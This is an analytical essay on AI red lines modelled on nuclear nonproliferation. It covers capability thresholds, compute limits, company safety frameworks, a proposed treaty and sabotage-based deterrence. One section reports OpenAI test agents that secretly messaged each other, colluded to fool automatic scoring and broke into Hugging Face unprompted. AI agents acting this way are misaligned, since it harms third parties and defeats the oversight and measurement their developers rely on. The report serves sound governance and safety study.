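Gan's model also suggests that a red line drawn late could leave very little time. The model tracks AI progress from being able to automate machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, because better AI models speed up the research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, applies the same reasoning to threats of sabotage. Such threats can hold back a rival's AI program only if a government can see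 the program and disrupt it before the rival gains a decisive advantage.

### Abilities that developers find by testing

Unlike the designers of a centrifuge plant, who know what it will produce, AI developers often don't know that a model can do something until they test it. Outsiders then depend on what the developers tell them. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves depend on the same tests.

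Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provided an example in November 2026 when it disclosed a new attack on lattice problems that it had found using unreleased models (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). These mathematical problems underlie new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic showed the results to several panel members on November 16. The public learned of them on November 30.

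The attack did not break the standards. It would require a large quantum computer, and against the current standards it would take vastly more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew. Its importance is mostly theoretical, although the panel expects others to improve it.

Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a more worrying discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

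The models therefore had this ability before the companies knew about it, and the companies and the US government knew before anyone else. A foreign government could not have discovered the ability by watching Anthropic's data centers, and it still can't work out how late it learned. Outsiders found nearly all of Iran's work on fissile material but were slow to learn what its leaders had decided. With AI, they may find the data centers and still not know what the models can do.

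A government could reduce this delay by requiring domestic developers to share test results. It could also test its own country's best models and assume that a rival with similar models has similar abilities. The second method works only if the country's models are at least as advanced as the rival's, and it would miss an ability that depends on special training or tools.

### One model for research and attack

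Nuclear capability, decision and use are separate stages partly because turning uranium into a bomb is a distinct physical step. That step takes time, leaders normally have to order it, and a state can undo much of the work. Only some applications of AI fit this pattern.

A general-purpose model may become dangerous without any physical change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reported that human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography and mostly managed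 the project. According to Willison (2026), a software developer, the main human contribution was encouraging the model not to give up.

Anthropic published the result, which helps people who design safer systems. A spy agency with the same model could have given it the same task and kept the answer secret. In this way a model is more like chlorine than sarin, because whether it is a weapon depends mainly on what its holder intends. To build a bomb, an Iranian engineer would have had to cast uranium metal and test explosives, while someone using a model to attack a computer system may only have to write an instruction and get around the model's safeguards.

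Scaling up is also fast. A developer with one trained model needs only enough chips to run more copies, whereas a country that has built one bomb needs more uranium for the next. A hundred efforts at the price of the HAWK work would cost about $10 million, which a government could easily afford, though it would still need access to the chips. For attacks on software and codes, the gap between capability and use may be only days.

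### Why armed forces take longer

The gap is much wider when a military wants to use AI in combat, because it has to connect the model to its own networks, data and commanders. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how slow this has been in the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its forces to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. But certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a security clearance for an engineer takes most of a year. The Pentagon also lacks a common data system to give models the operational information they need. It often has no right to train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts leave that right with the supplier.

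Computing power is another limit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that demand for AI output for defense and national security far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of what the government will be able to supply. A military could have an excellent model but be unable to run enough copies of it for a war.

Even AI for office work took months to deploy. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was expected to launch the next month on a military platform for unclassified work. It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with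 Claude, partly because users of the military platform couldn't build agents.

Commanders also have to approve strikes. American targeting doctrine calls for identifying the target, estimating harm to civilians, and reviewing the strike's legality before they do. Kane and Chaudhry warn that this review can become a formality when a system recommends targets faster than people can check them. They cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had flagged as a suspected militant in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

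Outsiders can watch what happens during these delays. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed the command in October 2026 and that an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later. Such a command is the kind of military preparation that Levite and Dalton want intelligence agencies to look for in nuclear programs, though it doesn't prove that a government has decided to let machines choose targets.

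But most of the delay comes before the first use. The Pentagon had put Claude on its classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, which supplied the secure software and cloud services, according to Fortune (2026). Once this was set up, Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven targeting system to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Kane and Chaudhry report. By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models.

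Replacing a model thus took months, but the next replacement could be faster. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, American models, cloud services and operational data are starting to form a lasting system within classified networks. An armed force with such a system resembles a threshold state, because it has done the slow work in advance and can add a more capable model when one appears. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that a three-month lead in model quality can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to military use.

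Governments can also choose to shorten some of the remaining delay. Physics limits how quickly engineers can make a bomb work, but a government can waive a security review in an emergency, and the Pentagon has set up a board to waive requirements that aren't fixed in law. A government can't fix a shortage of chips, trained staff or usable data by waiving a rule, so an outside government estimating how soon a rival could use a new model in war should give those shortages more weight than the rival's normal approval times.

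### An attack that nobody ordered

A red line on the decision to attack assumes that somebody makes that decision. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person telling them to. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how this happened.

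To test how well its agents could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. Within three days, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Their instructions were to solve each task through one specified flaw, and the requests to join the attack came from other agents.

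About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test. A red line at public release would not have covered most of these agents. A red line based on hacking ability might have covered them, but OpenAI was running the test to measure that ability.

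If the victim had been a foreign government looking for an order to attack, it would have found only an order to run a security test. People at OpenAI did make decisions that mattered when they chose to run many agents at once, switch off safeguards, and give the agents a shared service that they could misuse to communicate. METR thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A red line on decisions could cover choices like these, and some proposals for AI red lines do place checks on developers' decisions. But the line would have to be specific enough for developers to know in advance which choices crossed it, and testing a model's hacking ability is also one of the main ways to discover that it is dangerous.

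The incident raises two further problems for a government that threatens to punish attacks. A rival whose agents carried out an attack could truthfully say that it hadn't ordered it, and a rival that had ordered one could falsely say the same. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned, but they still had to rely on AI agents they considered unreliable to read most of the material. A foreign government would be unlikely to get that much access during a crisis.

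The other problem is assurance, since a state whose companies run powerful AI agents may cross a red line on use without choosing to. A state can avoid being punished for using a nuclear weapon by leaving it in storage, but its restraint with AI depends on how well those companies control their agents. A threat of punishment could still help by making the companies more careful, but it would have to cover negligence as well as deliberate attacks.

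One incident can't show how often this will happen. The test required agents to hack software, many of the tasks were impossible, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some situations. These conditions made an attack more likely than it would be in ordinary office work. But developers have good reasons to test hacking abilities, so similar conditions will probably recur.

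### Undoing a capability

After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. Disabling a model this way is much quicker than dismantling a centrifuge plant, but harder for a rival to trust. Inspectors could confirm that Iran had diluted some of its uranium, but if they watched a company delete a model, they still wouldn't know whether another copy existed. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

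Chips are easier to deal with, because inspectors could count them and watch their owner switch them off or destroy them. Losing the use of these chips would limit how many copies of a model a country could run and how quickly it could train a replacement. But the country would still have the models on its disks, and even a much smaller set of chips might be enough to run a few copies.

Some discoveries also remain dangerous after the model that made them is gone. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in the mathematics of the encryption, so anyone who learns of them can exploit them until organizations replace that encryption. The two companies had planned to replace it over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

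## AI red lines on what a model can do

A capability red line for AI is set at an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The developer or an outside group tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the developer must add safeguards, or stop training or releasing the model until the safeguards are ready.

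AI companies call this kind of line a capability threshold. Most thresholds are promises companies make about their own conduct, so they are weaker than the red lines governments drew for Iran. The company chooses which ability the threshold covers, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and carries out the response. Iran never had that much control over how others judged its program.

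### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with several thresholds. The table shows one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and one from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | How the company checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
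| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", probably because AI is automating the research | Measures of progress across models, tests on research tasks, and forecasts | Tighter security, fuller logs of AI development, more tests of model behavior, and published risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | "Critical" cybersecurity: with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step | Evaluations of hacking ability | Stronger safeguards |
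| Google DeepMind | A model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Regular "early warning" tests, meant to sound before a model reaches the threshold | A plan for safeguards, and a review of the safety argument before release |

Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean AI progress at twice its normal pace. If developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is more demanding than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. The trend must also seem likely to speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing down.

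OpenAI's threshold had its first serious test in August 2026. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical hacking ability, and it paused some of the work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, announced closer monitoring of the company's models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) put the extra compute for this monitoring at about 20 percent. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it later released the model with stronger safeguards.

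Reaching the highest level on OpenAI's scale therefore slowed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI did halt training of its most capable models for eleven days from September 20, but that was because a research model had gained limited internet access.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable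 of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar commitments by 2025.

Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

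Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also cited competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

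Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author's personal defense of the change, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defense against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the promise was weaker from the start than many people thought.

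The ambiguity argument would apply even to a company with no competitors. If the tests can't show whether a model has crossed the red line, an automatic pause will come too often or not at all. But the ambiguity is also a reason to let somebody other than the company decide, since a developer losing money during a pause will find it easy to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it says it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Both promises require it to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. In *We Must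 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Since February, Anthropic has relied mostly on its own willingness to do so.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Nine months later Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces how the company's account changed in its filings before its initial public offering. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had crossed the threshold, judging by its general pace and its forecasts for later models rather than the performance of current ones.

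A day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Outsiders had been arguing over the same question. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Webull reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", or stop registering improvements. METR, which had access to the private version of the August report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but found it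 plausible that they had already crossed the line. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they hadn't. A day later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the recent pace was about twice the earlier one, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders also can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

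A forecast is still a sensible trigger, because a company that waited for test scores to show faster progress would act only after the research behind those scores was finished. But outsiders must take the forecast on trust. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold brought the plans in the table into force and made outside review compulsory for any risk report that covers such models and has major redactions. It did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. On December 2, it still listed the July version of its policy as current.

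### Limits on training compute

Governments can also limit what goes into a model. The usual measure is training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute is capable enough to pose systemic risks. The threshold doesn't prohibit training such a model, but the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade regulators that the presumption is wrong in its case.

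Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could lead to human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

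| Training compute in FLOP | What applies, or an example |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | Requirements under a US executive order, since rescinded |
| More than 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned under the proposed treaty |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed under the treaty with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

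DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, but four times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the treaty's limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

To enforce these numbers, the coalition would have to find the chips. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

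A rough calculation shows what 16 chips can do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get half of that in practice, so the group manages about 8 × 10¹⁵. The time to reach the treaty's ban is then:

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years

The same chips would pass the lower limit of 10²² in about two weeks, so a small hidden group could do some unapproved training, but it would need years to reach the banned range.

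Better training methods would shorten those years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the 16 chips would need about five months, instead of four years, to match a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

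Besides large training runs, the treaty would therefore ban research that would make general AI models more capable or help people evade the inspectors, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and that governments could keep track of it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That may be optimistic, because the 2015 deal with Iran also limited material and banned certain research, and the research ban was much harder for inspectors to check than the limits on material, even though it covered far fewer people.

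The coalition would start by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. If it found one of these countries working toward superintelligence, it would move on to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then to disrupting the work by other means. This last step makes the treaty's limit a red line in the full sense.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign. In 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But they warned that limits on training would not be enough once a model could substantially automate AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, with much more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's determination in November suggests that the world is close to that point, so a treaty written now would probably need those controls from the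 start.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

AI chips, like centrifuges, are specialized equipment that inspectors can count and that also has civilian uses. More training compute, like more enrichment, generally makes the product more dangerous, so a government can set a measurable limit on either.

The comparison fails over time. A bomb's worth of uranium will take about as much enrichment work in ten years as it does now, but a limit in FLOP goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed keeps falling to a third each year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the treaty's limit after about 15 months:

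4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3^1.26 ≈ 10²⁴

The 15 months run from when DeepSeek trained the model, before its release in January 2025, so on this trend developers could already do it. A government can lower the limit every year, but it then has to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary home computers.

Compute is also a poor guide to which abilities a model has. Uranium enriched to 90 percent can be used in a bomb whoever made it, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their abilities in virology or hacking, depending on their training data. A developer can also add abilities later with better tools or further training. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stockpile years after a country made it, but they can't tell from a finished model's file how much compute went into it. If they weren't watching during training, they have to rely on the developer's records.

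These weaknesses matter less for a limit like the EU's, which only selects models for closer examination. If the limit is somewhat wrong, some harmless models get extra tests and a few risky ones go without them. Much more depends on the treaty's limit, which is why Scher and colleagues add chip tracking and a research ban.

### What experts thought of these lines

Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, asked experts about such thresholds in autumn 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD on AI, and the rest were AI researchers at leading institutions. Of the participants who gave their details, nearly a third lived in the United States, and academia, government, companies and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter.

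The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined a "red line" as an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds, and a "capability threshold" as one whose acceptability also depends on the safeguards. The table gives average ratings.

| Statement | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| This type of threshold should exist | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
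| After a crossing, the company should tell the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| After a crossing, the company should tell an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| After a crossing, the company should pause development and deployment | No figure | 0.83, if it can't add adequate safeguards | 1.27 |

The experts were lukewarm about compute thresholds and disagreed about them more than about anything else in the survey. But they agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is unacceptably risky (1.20). People from companies tended to oppose using compute even to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while everyone else tended to favor it (0.79).

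They liked capability thresholds better but agreed that the limits of current evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They most strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), which is roughly how the companies' frameworks work. The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

The survey is a limited guide to policy. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that they may have implied as much in their questions. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026. It was easier to agree in 2024 that a company should pause at a red line than it would be with a valuable model waiting for release.

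The survey repeats a red line that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024, under which no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Astra, for example, probably has this ability, judging by OpenAI's description. Under the red line, the model should not exist in its present form, but under OpenAI's threshold, the company could release it with enough safeguards.

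### Early warning and irreversible harm

The main argument for a capability line is that it leaves time to respond. OpenAI suspected on August 7 that Astra had crossed such a line and was sure by September 1, and it could tighten its monitoring in between. With a line on use, it would have had to wait until somebody used the model in an attack.

But AI abilities can improve so quickly that little time is left. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Solving puzzles isn't dangerous, but a dangerous ability could improve as fast. Anthropic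 publishes a risk report every three to six months, so as few as one or two reports could come out during an improvement that large.

If a regulator had set a limit at 80 percent, the two November scores would have put the same model below it on one setup and above it on the other. The rule would have to specify the setup, and a user might still find one that produces a higher score.

Supporters can answer that short warning is a reason to set the line well before the ability becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests and Anthropic's use of forecasts do this. But an earlier line depends more on predictions that may be wrong.

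Another argument for acting early is that some harm would be permanent. Nobody could recall a model's published weights or undo a pandemic started with a model's help. Scher and colleagues want to keep anyone from training dangerous models, because once a model is trained, governments must also prevent its use for as long as copies exist.

The reply is that an ability doesn't cause harm by itself. While a company keeps the weights private, it can limit who uses the model, monitor what they do and switch it off. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest for models whose weights are published or might be stolen. Experts outside the companies tended to want separate thresholds for models with published weights (0.52), while those inside tended not to (−0.42).

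### Harmless uses, preventive attacks and the lack of a safe side

Like a limit on enrichment plants, a red line on capability would mostly restrict people who have good reasons for wanting what it prohibits. A model that can find unknown security flaws can help a company repair its software as well as help a criminal break in, and one that can explain how dangerous viruses work can help design vaccines.

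How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. Anthropic blocks most users from dangerous biological help but exempts some trusted ones, so a vaccine researcher can be inconvenienced but still do the work. OpenAI's extra monitoring is expensive, but its customers still got Astra. If crossing the line meant a ban, as under the treaty, the losses would be much larger. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and accept that the world would forgo some benefits of better ones.

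A more serious objection is that a red line on capability can become a permanent reason to attack. The countries with the leading developers would always be near the line or across it, as Iran was across the American line on enrichment for nearly twenty years. A rival that had announced such a line could bomb or sabotage their data centers whenever it chose and cite any new model as the reason.

However, a rival that feared being left behind would have a reason to attack even if no one had announced a red line. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the danger arises because one side can't see what the other is doing, so an agreed limit with inspectors in the data centers would reduce it. This reply works for a treaty that both sides have signed. If one government announces a limit for another without its agreement, it gets a pretext for war but no inspectors to reduce the danger.

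Leading developers may also have no way to avoid crossing a red line, because they can't reliably promise to stop short of an ability that they discover only after training. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even harder to avoid because it depends on the pace of the company's whole research effort, which Anthropic would have to slow to get back below the threshold. If crossing a line had serious enough consequences, a developer might prefer to test less thoroughly to avoid finding out that it had crossed it.

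One solution is to treat developers as compliant if they have adequate safeguards, even if the model has the prohibited ability. This would give them a reason to test their models, though somebody would have to judge the safeguards. Compliance is easier to establish under the treaty, because a developer that keeps its existing models and trains nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP has clearly complied. But the leading companies would have to stop the large training runs that made them leaders, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead.

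OpenAI has proposed a series of shared thresholds at which it and its competitors would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A company that stopped to work on safety would then know that its rivals had to meet the same requirement. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where that threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

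## AI red lines on decisions and on uses

A government that draws a red line on the decision to build a nuclear weapon watches for a single order. AI development has no equivalent order, but the closest choices are starting a very large training run, letting AI models build their own successors, and launching a national project to get permanently ahead of every rival.

A training run is the easiest of these to put a date on, because it has a starting day, a budget and a lot of hardware. But companies routinely start large runs to improve their products. If a government treated every large run as an order to build a weapon, it would in effect be drawing a red line on capability, and would get the same false alarms.

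Letting AI models build their successors is more like ordering a weapon to be built, since it could quickly produce abilities far beyond today's. But developers may get there gradually, without deciding on any particular day. They already have models write code and run experiments, and they can hand over more of the work whenever a better model arrives.

A national AI project would look the most like Iran's Project AMAD. A commission that advises the US Congress has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that satellites could easily spot the site. A rival would still have to judge whether the project was meant to dominate others or to keep up with them. In the United States, private companies usually make all these choices, so a spy looking for a president's order might not find one.

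### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could use the technology to dominate them or lose control of an AI that might destroy them. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the threat of sabotage to discourage states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

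In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" triggers sabotage by its rivals. The paper's most concrete example is an intelligence recursion, which means AI research that runs with no people involved. If a developer had one AI researcher that worked 100 times as fast as a person and copied it 10,000 times, it would on paper have the labor of a million researchers. The paper assumes a much smaller gain, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. It argues that a developer who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

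A state responds in steps, beginning by spying on the rival's developers. It can then turn to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with a model's weights or making chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary.

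They consider the threat believable because data centers are hard to protect. Building a large one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

They also suggest ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other the steps of the response in advance and build data centers far from cities. They would also open data centers to inspection, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. Inspection provides the assurance in this scheme because it lets a state that runs ordinary services show that nobody needs to attack it.

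*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares the approach to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison fits because both use preventive action against a project that hasn't yet produced a weapon. It also suggests a weakness in the approach, because the 2025 strikes left Iran with most of its enriched uranium.

### Whether anyone could see the trigger

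Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Cold War deterrence had a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. An intelligence recursion is a much less clear trigger. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, which also proposed the superintelligence treaty, gives several reasons why a rival would struggle to use one as a red line.

A red line on using automated AI researchers comes very late, because a government that waits until they are at work has little time before they produce something decisive. Developers also approach this line gradually, so a state could take many small steps without any of them clearly justifying an attack. Ordinary products make these steps harder to interpret, because a model that a company trains to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research as well.

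MIRI also argues that the case for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to a crossed red line it can't detect, and it needs the inspectors to detect it. MIRI thinks the solution would be to threaten broader targets, which looks a lot like blackmail.

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports the critics. Even METR, which had private evidence from the company, couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would presumably know much less.

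In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes such uncertainty could cause. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and sabotage its data centers, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American agencies might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that made each chip far more useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

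Arnold adds that there are many places to watch, including at least a dozen American companies working on advanced models. Monitoring is also provocative, because a spy with enough access to monitor a project usually has enough to steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal contains a usable red line. If a huge fleet of AI agents is designing the next generation of AI on its own, they say, a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting it. They also think the rival would have time to act, because most projections have this process taking months to years to reach superintelligence. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days to weeks.

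This disagreement matters a great deal. Suppose a rival needs eight weeks to notice a recursion and four more to sabotage it. If the recursion takes 26 weeks, the rival has 14 weeks to spare. If it takes three weeks, the rival is nine weeks too late. Even in the slower case, the delay is expensive:

12 weeks × 10 (the speedup) = 120 weeks of ordinary progress

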